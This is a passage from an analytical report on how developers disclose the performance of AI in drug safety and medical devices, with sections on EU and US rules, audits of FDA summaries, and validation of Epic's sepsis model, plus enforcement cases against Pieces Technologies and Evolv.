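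Developers may still have to disclose information under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Contracts will probably matter most. The federal rule had given large and small hospitals the same information. A large hospital group can still make the old 31 items a condition of purchase, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for.

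Some tools may now fall outside both sets of US rules. For example, the FDA doesn't review software that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's history if the software meets the four conditions. Once HTI-5 applies, the certification programme won't require the developer to state the software's performance in a standard form either. The clinician may get only a general description.

### Medicines: manufacturing and joint principles

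In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22, on AI, to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines for consultation. The draft covers AI in critical manufacturing tasks that affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. One such task would be checking the fill level of Drug B vials with a camera, as in the FDA's hypothetical example.

The draft is stricter and more specific than most of the instruments above. Manufacturers would have to define the intended use, choose metrics and set pass marks before testing. The pass marks could not be lower than the performance of the process the model replaces. A company that had never measured how many underfilled vials its staff catch would have to do so first. The test data would also have to be independent of the training data, a requirement that the CIOMS disclosure list omits. The draft excludes generative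 AI, large language models and models that keep learning during use from critical tasks.

All this information would go to inspectors, not the public. If inspectors found serious failings, the manufacturer could lose its certificate of good manufacturing practice or its licence. Annex 22 doesn't cover drug safety monitoring, but a company with a single quality department might well apply the same standards to both.

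The ten principles that the EMA and the FDA published in January 2026 apply to drug safety monitoring, because they cover AI that produces or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including after it goes on sale. One principle calls for assessing the complete system, including how people work with it. Another calls for plain-language information for users and patients about performance, limitations, underlying data and updates. This comes close to the purpose of the CIOMS list, but the principles set no required metrics, deadlines or penalties. They may mainly shape later rules and let regulators ask questions that companies can't dismiss as one agency's preference.

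### What binds AI inside drug safety monitoring

Software that codes, sorts or compares case reports usually falls outside the AI rules described so far. It normally isn't a medical device, because it doesn't diagnose or treat individual patients, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention pharmacovigilance. However, a tool that told a doctor whether to stop a particular patient's medicine could be a device, and a chatbot that takes reports from patients in the EU has to make clear to them that they are dealing with AI.

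Neither EU nor US law specifically requires a company to publish how well its drug safety software performs. General drug safety law still makes the company responsible for the result, whatever tools it uses.

In the EU, the company that holds a medicine's marketing authorisation must keep a master file describing its pharmacovigilance system. Under Commission rules from 2012, the file must describe the computer systems used to receive, collate, record and report safety information, and assess whether they are fit for purpose. The rules don't mention AI, but a language model that extracts data from incoming reports is part of such a system.

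According to CIOMS's summary, the EMA's 2024 reflection paper makes companies responsible for validating their models and requires them to include their AI operations in their pharmacovigilance systems. The paper allows a more flexible approach to modelling in drug safety than in some other areas, for example in software that scores the severity of reports, but companies must still show that their models work. The EMA plans further guidance, including on drug safety.

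US regulations require companies to have written procedures for handling adverse event reports, to send the FDA reports of serious and unexpected events within 15 days, and to keep records for ten years. Separate rules require companies to validate the systems that hold electronic records. The FDA's draft framework for drugs covers adverse event processing but isn't binding.

The European Commission can fine a company that holds an EU-wide authorisation up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for breaking its obligations. The FDA may withdraw approval of a drug if the company fails to keep records and make the required reports. These penalties are for failures of the drug safety system, not for low software scores. If software for screening the literature misses ten articles and the company sends no reports about them, the company is in breach for not reporting, even if it accurately disclosed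 the software's recall. A company that never measured recall might go unnoticed until an inspection.

### What inspectors can ask to see

National authorities in the EU can request a copy of the master file at any time, and the company has seven days to supply it. Inspectors can also examine the records of the company and of firms it hires for pharmacovigilance work. It is less clear whether they can examine the records of a vendor that only licenses software to the company, so the contract should give the company access to the vendor's test results.

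The general rules don't list records for AI. The table shows what the duty to demonstrate fitness for purpose implies in practice.

| What an inspector may want to know | Record that would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Which steps use AI, and since when | Master file and change records |
| Whether the system was good enough before launch | Test plan, pass marks set in advance, description of the test set, results |
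| What the vendor tested and what the company tested | Vendor's report and the company's own evaluation |
| Which version handled a particular report | Log of model versions, prompts and thresholds |
| What staff did with the output | The system's answer stored beside the final human decision |
| Whether performance later changed | Results of periodic checks and any action taken |

If a company's database keeps only the final entry, nobody can tell whether an assessor corrected the software or accepted its mistake. CIOMS observes that a company can show compliance more easily if it keeps the human decision together with the AI output and the explanation the person saw.

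Stored explanations can mislead an inspector, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the real ones. CIOMS therefore suggests that companies test whether these reasons are faithful before accepting them into the audit trail. For example, if the model says it classified a reaction as serious because the patient went to hospital, the company can delete the sentence about the hospital from the report and run the model again. If the answer doesn't change, the stated reason may not have been the real one, although another detail in the report could have supported the same answer. A separate method used to explain a model's output also needs validation.

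Durand presents the CIOMS governance grid as a structured guide for documenting a system over its life. It could help a company organise its file for inspectors, but it would not meet the legal requirements alone, because inspectors want to see the test results as well as the name of the person responsible for them.

### Reasons to withhold details

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public. CIOMS says that intellectual property, competitive advantage and the complexity of large models make it hard to publish code and parameters, and that patient privacy makes it hard to share test sets. But developers can use these reasons to withhold more than is justified.

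Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold code, model weights, prompts and details of the training data, since a competitor could copy them, but a weak reason to withhold test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a name-removal tool from knowing that one found 155 of 179 names. A developer may still fear losing customers to a rival with a better score, but disclosure should let customers make that choice.

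Commercial pressure of this kind can lead companies to hide harm. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) compare AI evaluation with earlier cases in which companies presented evidence selectively, including that of the painkiller Vioxx. They say its maker, Merck, deliberately obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to a substantial risk of heart disease.

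Privacy can limit which results a developer publishes, as well as which examples. Suppose a developer reports recall by country and age group, and one cell reads "pregnant patients under 18, Malta: one of two cases found". A reader who knows one of those patients may learn that somebody reported a drug reaction for her. The developer can merge small groups in the public version and give the regulator the detailed table.

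The third reason is that a public test set stops being a fair test. Developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, since the training text of a language model may include anything on the web. If a share *l* of the items has leaked and the system gets all of those right, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − *l*) × true accuracy + *l*

A system with a true accuracy of 80% scores 86% when 30% of the items have leaked. Readers can't correct the figure because they don't know what share of the items leaked. This is a strong argument for keeping the test items secret, but not the test's design. A developer can still disclose the number of items, their source, the definition of each category, and how well the labellers agreed.

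Developers can also disclose examples without revealing all their content. McCaslin and colleagues discuss tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, where printing a full question might be dangerous. In their example, they black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keep the structure of the question and answer. They also report that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A drug safety company could likewise state how typical each masked example is.

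### Confidential files and third-party statements

A confidential file lets the regulator check the details without revealing them to competitors or malicious readers. But the buyer and the assessor still have to take the published figure on trust, and outside researchers can't look for errors that the regulator missed. The file on a drug safety system may also go unread until an inspection.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to connect the confidential file with the public report. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the number of test items, the model version, the method of grading and the human baseline. Evaluators score each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it states in the report that it has withheld them, gives them to an independent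 third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement about them.

The standard also requires the information to appear in a single document. A developer that omits the human baseline doesn't get credit for one that somebody else published in a separate paper. This rule would help buyers of drug safety software, who may otherwise have to piece the information together from a leaflet, a conference poster and a contract annex.

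STREAM is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a badly designed evaluation, although readers would then have the information they need to see its flaws.

There is some evidence that AI evaluation needs more outside checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different settings, so the differences don't prove dishonesty, but they do show that a single reported score often isn't a stable measure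 of a model's performance. The study covers general benchmarks, so the rate of disagreement for regulated medical software could be higher or lower.

A third-party statement can also be uninformative. A buyer who reads "We reviewed the evaluation and found it satisfactory" doesn't learn what the reviewer saw. This invented statement would be much more useful: "The developer gave us all 600 test pairs and the system's output. We recalculated recall as 140 of 200, or 70%. We relabelled 100 pairs and disagreed with the developer on six. We could not check whether the developer had trained on the test pairs." The last sentence matters as much as the figures because it shows where a buyer still has to rely on the developer's word.

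The statement should also name who chose and paid the reviewer, because a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. A suitable reviewer may be hard to find in drug safety. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for example, has the expertise and the reports, but it develops its own software and would be judging potential rivals.

A third party can go further and run the test itself, on items that the developer never sees. This protects patients' records and prevents leaks, but results can still be inflated if a developer submits many versions and publishes the best score. Suppose 20 versions each have a true recall of 80%, the test has 200 positives, and the versions make their errors independently. The best score will average about 85%, by luck alone. Versions of the same system usually share many errors, so the inflation would tend to be smaller, but a buyer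 couldn't tell by how much. The third party should therefore limit the number of attempts and report that number beside the score.

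## What do public summaries of AI medical devices report?

People who are neither customers nor regulators can't demand a developer's test report, so they depend on what is already public. For AI medical devices, the largest public source is the FDA's online list of authorised devices, which links to summaries of the evidence. About 97% of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route usually doesn't require a new clinical trial, so for many devices there is no trial to summarise.

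Several research teams have counted what the summaries contain. They read largely the same documents, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

### A score out of 17

The AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score checks a summary against 17 categories of information about how a model was developed and how it performed. Like STREAM, it grades only the reporting, so a device that finds 60% of cases can outscore one that finds 95% if only the first device's summary includes that figure.

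The score averaged 3.3 out of 17 across 1,012 summaries of devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half reported no performance metric.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) condenses the testing described in the summary for Siemens's Biograph scanners, which combine two types of body scan. Siemens checked features such as resolution and image quality, and all of them "met the predetermined acceptance criteria". This wording doesn't give the criteria or the scanners' results, so it can't earn a point for a performance metric unless the figures appear elsewhere in the summary. The summary for Accelerate Pheno, a laboratory system that tests which antibiotics work against an infection, does better because it gives the results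 of the manufacturer's performance study.

### Clinical studies, metrics and subgroups

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public information on all 903 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%). For another 218 (24.1%), the summary stated that the manufacturer had done no such study, and for 180 (19.9%) it didn't mention whether there had been one.

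The 505 studies are often hard to assess. About half had no stated design. Another 193 were retrospective, using data collected earlier, often for another purpose. Only 41 were non-randomised prospective studies, and 12 were randomised trials.

Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Six team members extracted the data using a shared codebook. The table gives each team's counts as shares of all devices in its sample.

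| Information in the public summary | Windecker and colleagues (903 devices) | Lin and colleagues (691 devices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 183 (20%) | 166 (24%) |
| Specificity | 176 (19%) | 152 (22%) |
| AUROC | 82 (9%) | 43 (6%) |
| Positive predictive value | Not counted | 43 (6%) |
| Data by sex | 145 (16%) | 49 (7%) |
| Data by age | 117 (13%) | 37 (5%) |

Windecker and colleagues calculate their percentages from the 505 devices with a clinical study, and they found data by sex for 28.7% of them. Quoting that figure for all AI devices would give nearly double the true share.

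The two teams also seem to have counted different things for sex and age. Lin and colleagues counted a device only if its summary reported performance separately for each group. Windecker and colleagues looked for information on subgroups, which could be just the number of women in a study. The stricter count is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a device works as well for women as for men.

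Positive predictive value is among the least reported figures in the table, although a doctor needs it to decide whether to act on an alarm. Windecker and colleagues also found a few devices with a high AUROC but very low sensitivity or specificity. A summary that reported only the AUROC would have hidden this problem.

Many of the tests were also small. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. If 60 of 300 patients have the disease and the device finds 54 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%.

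### Has reporting improved since 2021?

In 2021 the FDA published principles of good machine learning practice, which encouraged clearer information for users. The average ACTR score then rose by 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is probably real, but it amounts to about one more item out of 17. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the principles caused it, since the types of device and reviewers' expectations may have changed over the same years.

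Lin and colleagues found a mixed picture when they compared devices from before 2021 with later ones.

| Information available | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 or later (254 devices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data published online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Measures of efficacy | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |

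Publications may have fallen only because researchers had had less time to write about newer devices. Lack of time can't explain the fall in safety results, because manufacturers supply those before authorisation. A single transparency score could rise while the most important safety information became scarcer.

### Three devices out of 1,357

A device can detect disease accurately without making anyone healthier, for example if doctors ignore it or earlier detection doesn't change treatment. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count the devices that researchers had tested for an effect on patients' health.

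Researchers used software to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025, then read the registry entries by hand. They counted a trial only if its main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, major illness, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities.

| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
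| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Industry sponsored 32 of them, and only nine reported any subgroup analysis. There were three trials for radiology's 1,059 devices and 12 for cardiology's 126.

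The method does not support the title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested". The 0.9% in the census covers only papers from registered trials. Windecker and colleagues counted 53 prospective or randomised studies in an earlier, smaller set of devices, which means many such studies must be unregistered or have registration numbers that the summaries leave out. Lin and colleagues searched the literature by hand and linked 272 of their 691 devices (39.4%) to at least one peer-reviewed paper.

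The summary will also usually omit trials that start after authorisation, because the manufacturer has already written it by then. Abulibdeh and colleagues' automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, could find some of these trials. But Lin and colleagues point out that a device may have a different name in a paper than in its FDA file.

Three is therefore better read as the number of devices this method can find in the public record. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the devices on the list.

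### Untested, or tested and not disclosed?

If a public summary doesn't report a test, the manufacturer may not have done it, or may have given the results only to the FDA. In their preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that critics often confuse these two cases, and that some apparent failures of rigour in testing are really failures of transparency.

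Carey, *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* (SaMD stands for software as a medical device), draws on FDA guidance and first-hand experience of developing several FDA-cleared devices. It says that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from images were probably tested on clinical data, even where the public summary doesn't mention it. It also says that the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that played no part in training the model. The claim about nearly all devices is informed, but it is offered as a suspicion, and people who have taken devices through the FDA's process have some interest in defending that process.

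Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may have received information that never became public, and that they looked only at the FDA's website. Lin and colleagues, however, say that manufacturers are expected to include most efficacy and safety data in the public summaries. They also checked the devices' instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis.

Abulibdeh and colleagues agree that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA has monitoring that the public can't see. But they argue that clinicians and patients still can't judge for themselves whether a device improves care. This is true even if Diab and Lotter are right about the testing, because a hospital can't compare two products using evidence that only the FDA has read.

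Manufacturers may have undisclosed evidence for the 180 devices whose summaries don't say whether there was a clinical study, but this is harder to argue for the 218 whose summaries say there was none. Some of those 218 may have been tested on stored patient scans without the manufacturer calling this a clinical study. The count also depends on how clinical testing is defined. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* included retrospective analysis of patient data and found no clinical testing reported for only 22.8% of devices.

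Clinical testing may go unreported more often in the shorter "special" 510(k) review. Among the orthopaedic devices, four of the seven that went through this review had no reported clinical testing, compared with 12 of 61 in the conventional process, though seven devices are too few to establish a pattern. Manufacturers generally use the special review when they modify their own devices, and Lotter told Carey that transparency declines as a device goes through further 510(k) submissions. A buyer of the latest version may need to trace the evidence back through several older summaries.

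A pilot study suggests that developers know more than they publish. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* scored answers to a detailed questionnaire about three medical AI tools. The tools earned 59% to 67% of the available points for transparency, about twice the typical score of European products judged on public documents alone (described below). The three tools weren't a random sample, and the two questionnaires were similar but not necessarily identical. Anecdotal evidence from the pilot suggests that business constraints were one of the main obstacles to fuller answers.

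#### Items that don't apply

Some items are legitimately left blank. For example, Windecker and colleagues write that software that generates work lists or links scans in a hospital's image archive may not need a clinical study. Software that removes noise from scans produces an image instead of a yes-or-no answer, so it has no sensitivity to report. Scoring every device out of 17 could penalise such devices.

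Dividing by the number of applicable items would be fairer. A device that reports five items would score 29% if all 17 applied to it and 50% if only ten did. However, someone would have to decide which items apply, and a manufacturer deciding alone could exclude items it did not want to report.

Diab and Lotter recommend mandatory checklists for 510(k) summaries and a database of performance tests run by a third party. A checklist would help most if manufacturers had to mark each item they would otherwise leave blank as "not tested", "not applicable" or "given to the FDA only". Auditors could then tell poor testing from poor disclosure.

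#### Recalls

If untested devices fail more often, recall figures should show it. Windecker and colleagues found that 30% of the 43 recalled devices in their sample had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. Lee and colleagues studied 950 devices and found that recalls mainly involved products without clinical validation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

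The link between missing studies and recalls is weak evidence that better-documented AI is more accurate, because devices can be recalled for reasons other than wrong predictions. In the Windecker sample, 67% of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with 24% of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The recalls listed by Lin and colleagues include lubricating grease that left marks on head scans and a faulty locking mechanism that prevented scanning. Software caused most of the recalls on their list, but often through lost data or slow start-up rather than wrong predictions.

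### What Europe publishes

European researchers can't repeat these audits on the same scale because, as Windecker and colleagues note, the EU has no public list of AI medical devices. The public summaries that EU law requires for implants and the highest-risk devices go into the EUDAMED database. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, the database records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI. Researchers therefore couldn't use it to pick out the AI products even if it were complete.

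| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public list of AI devices | Yes | No |
| Public summary for most AI devices | Yes, with large gaps | No |
| Devices in the audits described here | 691 to 1,357 | 14 and 26 |

Researchers have had to gather European products and their documents one at a time. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 authorised products on 55 questions, giving 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The median score was 16 points (29.1%). Vara scored highest with 33.5 points (60.9%), and SenseCare Lung scored lowest with 3.5 (6.4%).

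All 14 products had public information on the inputs they accept and the outputs they produce, but only five had information on where the training data came from, and three on how people had labelled it. The products with no scientific publications scored lowest, so much of the detail seems to reach the public through journals rather than documents that regulators require.

A second study, *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, found 26 AI products on the European and British markets that analyse images of stained tissue. Fewer than half had a peer-reviewed paper on their clinical validation, and some products or manufacturers didn't appear in public databases.

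Of these 26 products, 24 had entered the market under older rules that required no review by a notified body, the independent organisation that checks higher-risk devices in the EU. Nobody outside the company may have examined the tests before these products went on sale, so the argument that a regulator has seen the missing evidence is much weaker for them than for devices that the FDA has cleared.

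*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, describes proposals to publish more through EUDAMED and to specify in law what users should learn about training data, validation and risks. Marking which devices use AI would be an easy first step and would give auditors a list to sample from.

### Drug safety software

An audit like the American ones needs a list of systems and a public document for each, but drug safety law requires neither. So researchers can audit only systems that someone chose to write about, and even those papers may leave out performance results, as most papers on duplicate detection did.

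A sample of published systems probably also makes the field look better than it is, because companies have little reason to publish poor results. The eight-item CIOMS list could serve as a scoring sheet for drug safety, as the 17 categories do for devices. But to apply it to commercial software, an auditor would have to ask each vendor for its test report, and the vendors most worth checking could refuse.

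## What happens when disclosed performance is wrong or out of date?

Even if a vendor keeps its test report from outsiders, it can't easily stop customers from testing the product on their own records. Several hospitals did this with a widely used model for predicting sepsis, and the first results were much worse than the vendor's.

### An answer hidden in the data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that predicts sepsis. It scores each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

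*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At a score of 6 or higher, within the range Epic suggested for alerts, the published counts imply these results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
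| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Counting false alarms, staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

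In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gave two reasons why the tool was less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Epic's figure was right for its own definition, but in Singh's view that definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

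The timing matters because the model uses medication orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 3 p.m. and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 6 p.m. The order raises the model's score at 3 p.m., which looks like three hours' warning in an evaluation, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted.

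In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, changing only which predictions counted.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
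| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model could not pick out sepsis patients whom clinicians had not yet recognised. Some of the fall may be due to the model having less data, since clinicians had entered fewer orders by that point.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. In response to the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had examined the same model in clinical settings and published on its benefits for patients. Epic (2021) had already publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both sets of findings could be true, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion may still prompt a nurse or pharmacist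 to act sooner, which AUROC doesn't measure. But a hospital that bought the model to find cases its staff would miss had been relying on the wrong figure.

### The same model in different hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own records. The new version also uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which Epic told Becker's Hospital Review did not exist when it developed the first version.

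Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, for which the researchers cite an online meeting with the company. This time, the researchers' results were on average slightly better than the vendor's figure, but they differed widely between sites.

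| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold at which the model finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases found (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last two rows show how excluding patients can raise a score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers Michigan's recall from 60% to 42%. This count is harsh, since some of them were probably so ill on arrival that no alert was necessary. But a hospital manager who reads "60%" would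 probably not expect the calculation to leave out nearly a third of cases.

The thresholds also show why one hospital's settings may not suit another. To find 60% of cases, Michigan needed to alert staff at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Epic recommended starting at 25, which would find fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

The model did worse at specialist centres, where patients have more complex illnesses and often develop sepsis during their stay, than at hospitals where more patients arrived with it. The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre can't assume that a figure from general hospitals applies to it.

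The second version still outperformed the first at all four sites. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%.

#### One score per patient or one per prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They evaluated it with the usual method, which takes each hospitalisation's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. They also used an alternative method, checking the predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

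The AUROC was 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 by the alternative. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from about six false alerts for each true one to 24. The usual method counts a patient without sepsis who triggers 20 alerts as one false alarm, but a nurse has to deal with all 20.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while after the first. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. The study is a preprint from one region. Wong and colleagues found better hour-by-hour results (AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours) at sites that had tuned the model. Neither way of scoring is wrong, but readers can't estimate the number of alerts unless the disclosure states which one the developer used.

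### An error rate without a definition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. The software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised an error rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe" hallucinations.

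After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending the company patient data in real time. The state relied on its general consumer protection law. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement describes a hallucination as incorrect or misleading output. That covers everything from a wrong blood type to a phrase that might confuse someone, so the advertised rates depend almost entirely on what counts as "critical" or "severe". Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) gives both rates but defines neither word.

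The rates also need a denominator. If Pieces meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, its 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it meant one per 100,000 sentences, and each summary has 20 sentences, the same 5.4 million summaries could contain more than 1,000.

Either rate would be very hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, by the same calculation as for the low-risk trial participants. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could use software to read the summaries, but it would first have to measure how many errors the software misses.

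The settlement imposed no fine, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. If the company advertises accuracy figures in future, it must disclose what they mean and how it calculated them or, according to Kelley Drye, have an outside auditor substantiate the claims. Pieces must also tell current and future customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. Accounts differ on how long the terms last. Law360 says the state can demand proof of compliance indefinitely, while Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement expires after five years and that the state can end it after one.

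These terms address the same subject as the reference standard item on the CIOMS list. But they apply only to figures the company chooses to advertise, so it could also comply by publishing none. The settlement doesn't establish whether the original rates were true, and the company still stands by them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) concludes that Texas wants more reliable assurances about how well generative AI works. Given the remaining uncertainty about the original rates, it seems better to get those assurances before hospitals start using a product.

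### A scanner that could not meet all its claims at once

Evolv Technologies makes scanners that screen people for weapons at the entrances of thousands of US schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items.

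The BBC reported that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, which the BBC had disputed in its own investigations. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists other Evolv claims, including that the scanners ignored items such as laptops and water bottles, were more accurate than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%.

According to Gizmodo, the FTC alleged that a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner at a New York school in October 2022, and a stabbing followed. The school then allegedly raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. If that rate is the share of unarmed people who set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would go from about 250 needless searches each morning to 500. That many searches would make it hard to cut staffing costs by 70%.

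Evolv's scanner, like the sepsis model, has a decision threshold. A more sensitive setting catches more knives but also flags more lunchboxes, so claims about detection and false alarms are useful only if both come from the same setting. Buyers needed to know the share of weapons detected and the share of unarmed people stopped at each setting they might use.

The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons. It would also let some schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023, which matters because the contracts generally ran for several years. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. The Texas terms require Pieces to explain its figures, while the FTC's terms require Evolv to have evidence for its claims. The FTC's requirement seems to better protect buyers who wouldn't know how to judge an explanation.

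### How a true figure goes stale

A performance figure can also be correct when published and wrong a few years later. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied this using intensive care records from 2008 to 2019 at a Boston hospital. Epic's sepsis model was not public, so they built their own models from its published list of inputs. They trained each model on patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on that period and on later ones.

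| Model (AUROC) | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
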